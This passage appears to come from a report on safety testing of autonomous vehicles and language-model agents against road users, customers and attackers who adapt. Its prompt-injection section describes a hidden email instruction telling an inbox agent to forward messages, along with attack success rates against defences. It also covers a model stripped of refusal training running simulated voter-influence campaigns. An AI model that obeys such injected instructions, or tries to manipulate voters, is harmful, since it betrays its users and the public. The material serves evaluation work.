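Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated AV that retaliates. In their online game, a person's car and the AV arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and the car that starts closer has the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took. If someone drove onto the bridge out of turn, the AV backed off to avoid a collision. In the experimental group, it penalised that person in the next round by taking the bridge first and blocking it for a while.

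To work out the penalty, the researchers used a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses the best response. If $p$ is the AV's policy and $e(p)$ is the human's best response, the AV looks for

$$\max_p\ V_{\text{AV}}(p, e(p)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\text{human}}(p, e(p)) \le \theta$$

The AV maximizes its own payoff while keeping the human's payoff at or below $\theta$. A computer solves this by working backwards from the end of the game. For each state of the game, it lists the pairs of payoffs that the AV could bring about if the human always maximizes their own payoff. At the start of the game, it picks the pair that is best for the AV among those that give the human $\theta$ or less. Even a simplified bridge, with four positions per car and ten moves each, produced a game tree of 2.6 million nodes.

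Without the cap, the AV would do best by always crossing first. The harshest penalty would be to block the human forever, but with $\theta$ at 2 cents, the AV blocks the bridge for 18 seconds and then moves on. In the simplified game, the human earns 12 cents by crossing first and 10 cents by waiting, so pushing in gains 2 cents and the penalty costs 8 to 10 cents.

Everyone played 20 rounds, with 18 people in the control group and 37 in the experimental group. All 16 people in the control group who pushed in once did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the experimental group (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost in the next round". The penalty had little effect on how fair people thought the AV was, since 85% of the experimental group called its driving fair, compared with 91% of the control group.

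The penalty clearly worked in the game, but more than half of the people who experienced it still pushed in again. The AV also honked throughout each penalty round, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the horn's effect from the delay's. They counted how often people pushed in but did not estimate how often anyone would have been hurt.

On a real road, the AV would also have to meet the same driver again and recognise them. With a gain of 2 cents and a penalty of 8, a calculating driver would stop pushing in only if the chance of being penalised were above 25%. A fleet could get above 25% by recording number plates, but the company would then have to keep a file on everyone who had pushed in. If the AV blocked the next driver it met instead, the penalty would fall on a different person from the one who pushed in.

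An AV is also probably not allowed to punish anyone on a public road. If it sits on a bridge for 18 seconds, it delays everybody behind the offender, perhaps including an ambulance. California's vehicle code forbids driving slowly enough to block normal traffic, except for reasons such as safety, and punishing another driver is not a safety reason. The software will also make mistakes, such as punishing a driver who thought the AV was yielding to them.

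An AV can more easily justify withdrawing a courtesy. If it has been letting people go first when the law doesn't require it, it can stop doing so without obstructing anyone.

### Being unpredictable without being unreliable

A driver who knows that an AV always gives way can count on it. Sagheb and colleagues used a drone to test whether some randomness helps. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower, while the drone flew across their path. If a person insisted on going first, the drone had to back up.

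One version of the drone always yielded at the same distance. The other received an extra reward for keeping the person uncertain about its aims, and it switched at random between yielding early and yielding only at close range. Each person met each version 25 times, and the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing up.

The evidence that people had learned to exploit the predictable drone is weaker. The drone backed up more in the last eight meetings than in the first eight, but the reported p-value of 0.09 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.18. People may simply have kept away from a drone that sometimes came close, and coming close to people would be an undesirable way to make a car safer.

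The maker of an AV can make it unpredictable about who goes first, but the car must always brake if a collision threatens. At 30 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop. The AV can vary its decision only while it has more than that distance in which to stop, plus some margin.

Suppose that pushing in saves a driver 2 seconds if the AV gives way, and costs 4 seconds if the AV keeps going and the driver has to brake. If the AV keeps going with probability $q$, pushing in pays only when

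$$2(1-q) > 4q$$

which means that $q$ is less than one third. An AV that takes its turn half the time therefore removes the incentive without hitting anybody. Drivers can know these odds and still not know what the AV will do next. But a driver who refuses to brake will still get through, because the AV will always stop in the end. Randomness can deter people who want to save time, but it can't deter somebody who is willing to risk a crash.

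### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo has made its cars more assertive. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalled that a Waymo would always let the other car go when both reached a four-way stop together. Now it is more likely to take its turn. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, as saying that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

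SFist (2025) also reported Waymo's claim that assertiveness makes its cars more predictable. This need not contradict the drone experiment, because a predictable car is hard to exploit if people expect it to take its turn.

Several incidents occurred or came to light after the change. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and a pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. MotorBiscuit reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Waymos that allegedly passed stopped school buses, and that schools in Austin had reported 19 violations. EVMagz carried a headline about a voluntary software recall over behaviour near school buses. None of these reports shows that greater assertiveness caused the incidents.

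Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 100 million driverless miles, but its earlier, more cautious software drove some of those miles, so the figure doesn't settle the matter either.

None of this reporting measures whether people now push in less, and the evidence about the cars' behavior is mixed. Some people quoted by InsideEVs find them pushier, but a reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) described them freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles.

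A change of this kind can be most dangerous when it is first released. In the junction example, suppose drivers have learned to push in at 20% of encounters when the maker releases a more assertive version. The new version is more often already moving when somebody pushes in, so it stops too late once in 200 times instead of once in 1,000.

| | Drivers who push in | Chance of a collision when they do | Collisions per million encounters |
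|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, after drivers adapt | 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| New software, first day | 20% | 1 in 200 | 1,000 |
| New software, after drivers adapt | 2% | 1 in 200 | 100 |

The update eventually halves the collision rate but first makes it five times as high, because drivers are still relying on what they learned about the old version. The final rate is still five times the maker's limit of 20. For the new version to meet that limit, drivers would have to push in during only 0.4% of encounters. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a maker should introduce such a change gradually and tell people about it.

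### Planning for what people will learn

The AV in Sagheb and colleagues' first user study lost its influence because it expected people to respond in the same way every time. Their planning framework lets the person's habits change. Let $z$ be the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and $\psi$ the rule by which they revise it. If $x$ is the situation, $a$ the person's action and $b$ the AV's action, then

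$$z' = g(x, a, b, z, \psi), \qquad \psi' = G(x, a, b, \psi)$$

where $z'$ and $\psi'$ are the values at the next step. The first equation describes the immediate effect of a merge, for instance that the driver becomes more cautious. The second describes what repeated merges do, for instance that the driver stops responding with caution and starts to speed up instead.

The AV can't observe $z$ or $\psi$, so it assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities as it watches the driver. It then chooses the action with the highest total expected reward over present and future encounters. It may give up a merge now if merging would teach the driver to block it in later encounters.

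Sagheb and colleagues first tried this on simulated drivers, who became more aggressive if the AV had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. Over 100 encounters, the new planner had fewer collisions than one with a fixed model of people. The test favoured the new planner because its model already included drivers switching between these two behaviours, so it only had to infer when they switched.

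Twenty people then drove with a steering wheel and pedals, meeting each of three AVs 60 times, half on a highway and half at an intersection. The first AV used the fixed model, the second added random disturbances to that model's steering and acceleration, and the third used the new framework. All three slowed people down at first. By the end, participants had learned to exploit the first two, but the third still tended to cross the intersection ahead of them.

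The new planner also had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the AV with random disturbances. The statistical tests seem to treat the 600 encounters as independent, although the encounters came from only 20 people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values indicate. The second AV's poor results suggest that jittery steering does not replace uncertainty about who will go first.

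As in the earlier study, the AV's aim was to slow the human down. The results therefore don't show that a polite AV could use the framework to discourage people from pushing in, though the mathematics allows it. The experiment also involved only one human at a time. If each driver has two possible strategies and two possible rules for revising them, the AV has to consider 4 combinations for one driver, 1,024 for five, and over a million for ten.

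The framework also raises a worry about manipulation. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that influential robots "increase their own performance while manipulating the human's behavior". Participants found the new AV the hardest to predict and felt they had to change their driving more. A company that rewarded its cars only for their passengers' speed could end up training everyone else to get out of the way.

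Human drivers influence each other too, for example by edging forward at a junction, but they don't usually optimise the long-term habits of thousands of strangers. A company could reduce the problem by giving other people's delays the same weight as its passengers' and by publishing the rules its cars follow. An influence that still works when people understand it is much easier to defend. The bridge penalty and random priority with published odds would both still work, but a reward for keeping people unsure of the robot's aims wouldn't.

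### Training among drivers that also learn

In self-play, the simulated drivers around an AV learn at the same time as it does. If the AV gives way too readily, some of them may learn to take advantage of it during training, and the AV can learn to respond.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple did this on a very large scale. Its simulator, Gigaflow, produced 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. One neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them in each simulated world. Each agent had its own randomly chosen weights for goals such as arriving, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, so some drove cautiously, while a few would drive against the traffic. The agents couldn't see each other's weights, so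 the network had to learn to cope with all kinds of drivers.

The resulting program beat the best specialised programs on three benchmarks, although it had never trained on human driving. In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers attributed all of them to other road users or to faults in the data. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only 5 of them to be both avoidable and its fault. In a separate long test, it drove an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents.

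The other road users did not adapt in any of these tests. Traffic in the third benchmark, CARLA, followed hand-written rules, and the cars in nuPlan and Waymax used versions of the Intelligent Driver Model. In the long test, all the other road users were copies of the trained program, with their weights set to prioritise safety. The figure of 3 million kilometres was therefore measured among road users that were all careful and did not learn. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but those drivers share the road with drunk and distracted ones.

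The training also differs from a commuter's experience because the network has no memory of earlier encounters. A simulated driver can't recognise a particular AV and remember that it gave way yesterday, so the population learns what works on average against a mixture of drivers. This is still more demanding than training among drivers who never learn, but self-play also produced the Go programs and humanoid robots that exploiters later beat.

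Self-play can also produce behavior that doesn't suit human traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tested a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a much smaller network. In 63 test encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. This can work when both cars run copies of the same program, but a human on the side road wouldn't expect it.

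Sisask and colleagues also found that one careless driver made collisions much more likely, however careful the other was. In 49% of collisions during late training, at least one vehicle had a weight below 0.1 for avoiding collisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 19% expected in random pairs. An AV that has learned to rely on other drivers' care may therefore become less safe if people start to rely on the AV's care.

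A little human data seems to help with unfamiliar customs. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) penalised a self-play program for departing from a model trained on 30 minutes of recorded driving. Among replayed road users, the program's at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to 0.7% of scenarios, but it left the road in 1.4%, up from 0.6%. The 30 minutes came from the car that carried Waymo's sensors, so Waymo's software may have done some of this "human" driving. They tested the program with replayed traffic, IDM cars and copies of itself, none of which adapt.

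More self-play doesn't necessarily remove the remaining faults. *CounterPlay* (2026) started with a program that still had trouble yielding after 100 billion training steps. Continuing the same training hardly helped. When the program went back to the moments before its failures and learned from other driving styles, its score in crowded scenes was about 8 points higher than with continued training, averaged over eight kinds of traffic that included replay, IDM and SMART. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage from adding self-play traffic to a mixture of replayed and IDM cars.

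Developers are nevertheless moving self-play closer to use on real roads. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving learned through self-play carried over to real-world sensor data, which Apple's experiments did not attempt. PlusAI, a driverless-truck company, also describes training with self-play in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Neither source shows how people will respond to such vehicles after encountering them many times.

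### Repeating the tests after each change

Every remedy changes the policy $p$, and what other people learn depends on $p$. An exploiter trained against the old version may fail against the new one only because it learned the old version's weaknesses, as happened with the defended KataGo.

Earlier results with adaptive counterparts therefore don't carry over to the new version. After a change, the maker should:

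1. Run the old scripted tests again, to check that known faults haven't returned.
2. Let counterparts that learned from the old version meet the new one. This measures the danger in the first days after an update.
3. Train new exploiters and new learning partners against the new version, with at least the same budget as before. Some should start from scratch and others from the old counterparts, in case one approach gets stuck.

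This applies to any change that other road users can notice, such as a different following distance, a new use of the horn or a less recognisable roof sensor, but not to a new screen for passengers. It also applies to retraining a neural network, even if the car behaves identically in the standard scenes, because exploiters look for unusual situations, where the two versions may behave very differently.

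The cost of finding new attacks for each update gives makers a reason to update less often. In the Go experiments, finding new attacks took far more computing than defending against them, and a maker that updates every two months would need new attacks six times a year. It could save money by combining several changes into one release, but if drivers then began to behave differently, the maker would have more trouble telling which change was responsible.

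## Testing language-model agents among users and agents that adapt

Agents built on language models answer customers, write code and buy things for people, and their makers test them much as carmakers test AVs. The test covers the model together with its instructions and its tools, such as the ability to issue a refund. The simplest counterpart is a fixed list of prompts, which resembles log replay because the next message is sent regardless of the agent's answer. Another is a *simulated user*, a second language model with written instructions to play a customer. It reacts within a conversation as an IDM car does within an encounter. Testers can also put the agent among a fixed group of other agents. All of these counterparts are scripted, because none changes its rule from one conversation to the next.

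### How a simulated-user test works

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024. In each of its 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, the simulated user receives a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent receives a database, tools for changing it, and the company's policies. The two exchange messages until the user ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the database is in the correct final state and whether the agent gave the user the required information.

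The simulated user has instructions to reveal details gradually and to stop once it has achieved its goal. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that a simulated customer can't decide against the purchase, because the goal is part of its instructions. It also can't return the next day and use what it learned about the agent.

Newer versions make the single conversation more realistic. *τ²-Bench* adds a telephone-support task in which the simulated user also has to act, for instance by restarting a device. In 2026, Sierra added spoken calls, in which the caller may have an accent, be in a noisy café and have part of a sentence cut out by a bad connection.

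### Simulated customers and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer and collected three conversations for each of the 165 tasks. They also ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every run, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the easiest simulated users.

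People sent short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer, and were polite in 15% of their turns, compared with 49%. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once and to suggest another approach where a person would complain. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was when they played the customer. Four models built to imitate people made it look worse, probably because they were bad at following the task instructions.

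In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt that told the simulator about these differences moved some of its habits closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success with people as well as overestimate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria four tasks each from a set of 18. They had grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels, with three tasks per level, by how often a GPT-4o agent completed them in five runs with a simulated user. The levels ranged from never to always, so the agent's average with simulated users was 50% by construction. Its average with Americans was 45.2%. These averages are close, but the success rates at individual levels are not. Tasks that the agent never completed with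 simulated users had a 30.8% success rate with Americans, while tasks that it completed 60% of the time with simulated users had a 39.0% success rate with Americans.

Part of the first difference arises because the tasks were chosen by their results. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent had just been unlucky on some of the "impossible" tasks. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way. The agent's average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so a second simulated run would more likely have raised the success rate on those tasks than lowered it.

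Averages over people also hide differences between groups. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among the failed conversations they examined, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone in 62% of those with humans and 40% of those with simulated users. A developer who studies only simulated failures would probably spend too little effort on misunderstandings.

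Changing the model that simulates the user can also affect a result more than updating the agent would. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four agents on τ²-bench, with each of three models simulating the customer. One agent's retail score was 57.0 with one simulated customer and 80.7 with another. The agents' ranking varied less, and in telephone support it was the same with all three. Simulated users therefore seem more useful for comparing agents than for estimating the rates that safety claims need.

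### Customers who lose interest

The participants in these studies were paid to pursue a goal, whereas Chen used 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read the conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated how close the customer seemed to a purchase in the real message and in the simulated one.

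For customers who eventually paid, the two were almost equally close. Among those who didn't pay, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulated customers asked about prices where the real ones said they were busy.

Even an ideal simulator would show some of the pattern that leads Chen to conclude that simulators fail specifically with people who are about to leave. A customer knows privately that they are losing interest, but the simulator has only the conversation and a few facts about the family, such as the age and job of the customer's child. At best, it can write what such customers typically write at that point, which is too keen for those who will leave and not keen enough for those who will buy. When Chen told the simulator that it was allowed to be uninterested, its average error fell to about a fifth of its previous size, but the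 contrast between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, as one would expect if the simulator is roughly right on average but has no access to customers' private thoughts.

Still, the ordinary simulator makes customers too enthusiastic, which is dangerous because an agent that trains with them would learn that pressuring customers works. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones.

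### Testing the simulator

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the scores that developers use to judge simulated users. They introduced ten faults into a simulated user, such as approving broken work, stopping too early or favouring one agent, and checked whether the scores fell. Four published sets of scores detected six, five, six and none of the faults. The set that detected none comes from the 451-person study and was designed for customer service, while the new tasks involved building things such as web apps and games. None of the sets detected the favouritism, and some combined scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work.

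Their own set of scores caught all ten faults. But they designed it to fill gaps they had found in the other sets, so its perfect result is weak evidence that it would catch an eleventh. Similarly, the defended KataGo's perfect record against the old attack did not show that it could withstand new ones.

A stricter check is whether the agent succeeds and fails in the same cases with simulated users as with human ones. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) pairs each human session with a simulated one and compares the outcomes and who or what caused the failures. Two simulators with the same average success rate can score very differently on this measure.

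These comparisons between real and simulated users mostly describe first meetings. The 451 people had 495 conversations, so most had only one. Participants in the four-country study did their tasks in one sitting of about 40 minutes. The 351 real sessions that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used came from 348 users. These data help describe how people behave now, but they hardly help predict what people will learn.

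### What users do over several months

Two studies of chat logs follow the same users over time. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Across all users, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, and requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%. Individual users changed much less. Their messages became 6 to 10% more complex, and they completed at most 2% more tasks. Most of the overall change came from new users who behaved differently from the start.

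A population can therefore drift even when almost nobody in it learns. A simulated user fitted to data from April users would have been out of date by September, and a company that saw the drift in its logs might wrongly conclude that its customers were adapting to the agent.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed the wording of requests in about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of a free chatbot. People settled on a few ways of asking within a handful of sessions and mostly kept them. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again. The users chose when to switch, so the new model may not have been the cause. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that the chat collection used in this study contains unusually many expert users. Both teams could identify its users only by IP address.

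Still, people's habits seem slow to change, which is weak evidence against the worry that everyone soon learns to exploit an agent. The evidence is weak partly because most of these people wanted a summary or an answer, and the chatbot had no money to give away. Also, commuters who change little about how they drive in general may still learn very quickly that one kind of car always stops.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

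Some people deliberately look for weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences that had stopped fixed sets of attacks often failed once attackers could adapt to them. Developers now report such tests in *system cards*, the documents that describe how a new model was tested. Much of this testing concerns *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. For example, an agent summarising an inbox might read "forward last month's messages to this address" in an email and forward them.

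Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, contains tests with both kinds of attacker. The first used 1,804 attacks from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan had selected attacks that worked on several models and then kept them fixed. These are the chances that at least one attempt succeeds:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
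|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Anthropic left out models that had been targets in those competitions, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but the table shows how the remaining models respond to attacks that people developed against other models.

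In the second test, Gray Swan trained an attack program on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran the program unchanged against the new models, with 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. The program succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and at least once in 27 scenarios. This reversed the order from the fixed list, where Fable 5.1 had been the more robust of the two. In the coding part of that list, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

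The scenarios and the number of attempts also differ, so the attacker's training may not explain the whole reversal. But a reader who saw only the results from the fixed list would badly misjudge the risk.

Anthropic says it deliberately made these conditions favorable to the attacker, since a real one wouldn't know the exact scenario and might be noticed after dozens of attempts. But the program never trained against Fable 5.1 itself, which makes the test easier for the model. The program resembles an exploiter that learned to beat last year's AV. Training it further against the new model would probably raise its success rate, as happened with the Go programs. Anthropic warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

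TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, while hidden instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported robustness for the earlier GPT-5.5 against attacks the company already knew. OpenAI has since written that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to talk it out of its rules much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

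### From one attempt to two hundred

A success rate per attempt says surprisingly little about what a persistent attacker can do. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds in scenario $i$, and $\bar q$ the average over all $n$ scenarios. If the attempts are independent, the expected share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-(1-q_i)^k\big), \qquad \bar q \;\le\; S_k \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar q)^k$$

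The lower limit applies if a few scenarios always fail and the rest never do, and the upper limit applies if all scenarios are equally vulnerable.

With Anthropic's extra detectors for injected instructions switched on, the coding attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1. That average is consistent with at least one success in anywhere from 2% to 98% of scenarios after 200 attempts, and the observed figure was 18 of 40, or 45%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an average of 3.77% would be consistent with anywhere from 4% to 54% after 20 attempts. The upper limits assume that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure can exceed them. A card should therefore give the measured curve, as Anthropic does for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, rather than leave readers to calculate it from an average.

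In an Anthropic test, a version of the same model without its usual training to refuse harmful requests ran simulated campaigns to influence voters. In one campaign it scored 29.5 out of 32, which is within the range for a serious risk under the company's rules. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because other Claude models had played the voters. That caution was reasonable, and developers should be just as cautious when a simulated user makes an agent look safe.

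### Agents that trade and cooperate with other agents

Agents may soon often deal with other agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, is a simulated market in which some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. They find each other, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The researchers used invented consumers and businesses to measure how much the consumers gained and how easily sellers could manipulate the shopping agents. The shopping agents tended to take the first acceptable offer, so answering fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

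This is a fixed weakness, like an AV's habit of giving way. A seller who knew about it could exploit it by answering every enquiry instantly with a mediocre offer. The experiment doesn't show sellers discovering this, since the agents don't learn from one trade to the next.

The 2024 Concordia contest tested whether language-model agents can cooperate with partners they haven't met. Entrants submitted agents for written scenarios, from haggling to problems in which everyone gains only if enough people contribute. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that the agents had particular trouble persuading others and enforcing norms. An agent needs these skills when a partner is taking advantage of it. Like Melting Pot, though, the contest measures only how agents deal with strangers.

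An invented example shows what a partner could learn from repeated negotiations. A company's buying agent has instructions to pay up to 100 euros for a spare part, and it accepts any offer at or below that price. A seller's agent that keeps no record of past negotiations might ask for 60 euros every time. One that keeps records can try 64 euros, then 96, then 112, halving the remaining range with each answer. If the limit could be any whole number from 1 to 128, the seller's agent needs seven negotiations to find it. It can then ask for 100 euros every time, and the buyer's agent will accept.

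Two sellers that run on the same language model with the same weights may still differ in what they have learned, because the learning can be stored entirely in a text file of notes. To measure it, an experimenter would keep the buying agent fixed, let one group of sellers keep their notes, wipe the notes of a second group after each negotiation, and plot the price against the number of negotiations. If only the first group's prices rise, those sellers have learned. If both groups overcharge from the start, they have found a fixed weakness in the buyer without any experience.

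### How far the comparison with driving goes

None of the experiments in this section measures how fast people learn to exploit an agent in public use. The following points are therefore inferences, some better supported than others.

Trying to trick a language-model agent takes almost no time or effort. A commuter meets an AV perhaps 500 times a year, while a program can send 500 messages to an agent in an hour, and a failed attempt doesn't injure anyone. A trick that consists of text is also easy to share, because other people only have to paste it, whereas somebody who reads that an AV always yields still has to judge whether a gap is big enough.

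One policy often serves millions of users, and only one of them needs to find a weakness. Suppose that an agent has 10 million users, that 1 in 10,000 of them looks for weaknesses, and that each of those has a 1-in-500 chance of finding one in a given week. On average, users would then make two discoveries a week, with an 86% chance of at least one in the first week. A fleet of AVs also runs one policy, but its encounters happen one at a time and in public. When someone abuses a chatbot, the company may be the only one to see it, which slows imitation but also delays any outcry.

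Frequent updates have the opposite effect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new version in November, about ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Few carmakers could change how a fleet behaves that often. Repairs can be even faster. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocked a known way around the model's safeguards in over 99% of cases.

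But attackers can still use what they learned before a model was updated. Anthropic's browser tests used attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and these still worked on more recent models when the additional safeguards were off. A filter that stops 99% of attempts may also fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

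Deliberate attackers probably learn faster about language-model agents than drivers learn about AVs. Weak evidence suggests that ordinary customers learn more slowly than drivers do, because they have settled habits and little reason to experiment unless the agent controls something they want, such as refunds. Testers should therefore report results for attackers and ordinary customers separately.

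### A reporting template for one agent

The table below is filled in for an invented online shop that is about to release version 3.2 of its customer-service agent. The harm is a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The testers check the database for these refunds instead of asking customers, who may be happy to receive one. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that, of the conversations τ-bench's program had marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successes.

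| Counterparts | What they knew | Attempts | Did they learn about version 3.2? | Forbidden refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers, model A | Their own order and goal | 1 each | No | 20 in 10,000 conversations |
| Simulated customers, model B | The same | 1 each | No | 60 in 10,000 conversations |
| 600 people, paid a bonus for every refund | Their own order and goal | First conversation | Not yet | 3 in 600 conversations |
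| The same 600 people | Also what happened in nine earlier conversations | Tenth conversation | Yes | 12 in 600 conversations |
| 500 published attacks | Nothing about this agent | 1 each | No | 1 in 500 attempts |
| Attack program trained on version 3.1, then frozen | The old version's answers | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | No | At least one in 10 of 40 scenarios |
| Attack program trained on version 3.2 | The new version's answers | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Yes | At least one in 22 of 40 scenarios |

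The rates are 0.2% and 0.6% with the simulated customers and 0.5% with people in their first conversation. The first-conversation figure is based on only three refunds, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.5%, and the simulators may well be adequate for first conversations. By the tenth conversation, the rate rises to 2%. If experience made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 12 refunds would occur about 4% of the time, so learning is likely but not certain. To check whether something else changed in the meantime, testers could have a second group of people meet the agent for the first time while the first group has its tenth conversation.

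The last two rows show that the agent is vulnerable, even though the published attacks almost never succeed. The attack program did more than twice as well after training on the new version, so reporting only the frozen program's result would have understated the danger. The shop should also publish how the last row's result grew with the number of attempts, which here might be 2 scenarios after one attempt, 7 after ten, 15 after fifty and 22 after two hundred. The curve is still rising at two hundred attempts, so 22 is not a maximum.

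The rows use different units, so averaging them would not make sense. The first four estimate how often something goes wrong with customers of a certain kind, while the attack rows show what a determined person could achieve.

Below the table, the shop should list the exact versions of the agent and both simulator models, which filters were on, and whether the people could talk to each other between conversations. The table should also have a row for every kind of counterpart the shop expects its agent to meet, even if the entry is "not tested". Here that would include customers' own shopping agents with notes from earlier purchases, and people in their hundredth conversation. The shop can get a figure for those people only by monitoring the agent after release.

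## Wording the safety claim and watching it after release

Monitoring can correct a safety claim only if the claim lists the observations that would make it out of date. Most claims leave these out, along with who the counterparts were and how long they had to learn.

### A weak claim and a repaired one

The maker in the junction example might announce: "In a million simulated encounters, our AV had 10 collisions, well below our limit of 20." This is true, and it stays true after local drivers have learned to push in and the real rate has reached 200. Here is a repaired version, with invented numbers:

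> From 1 March to 9 May 2027, version 7.2 of our software will have at most 20 collisions per million encounters at junctions without traffic lights in the northern district, in daylight and dry weather. The other drivers are local people who want to save time, have read the press coverage, and have met this version at most 100 times. The claim does not cover people who try to cause a crash. In simulation, drivers pushed in a million times and 1,000 collisions followed. In a driving simulator, 200 volunteers met the AV 100 times each and pushed in 48 times in their last 4,000 encounters combined. The claim ends early if drivers push in at more than 1.8% of encounters in any week, if they push in at shorter distances than we simulated, or if we change how the car gives way.

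The figure of 1.8% follows from the limit. If drivers push in at a share $f$ of encounters, and each push leads to a collision with probability $h$, the collision rate is $f \times h$. With 1,000 collisions in a million pushes, $h$ could be as high as 1,064 per million (the top of the 95% interval), so the largest acceptable share is

$$f_{\max} = \frac{20}{1{,}064} \approx 1.9\%$$

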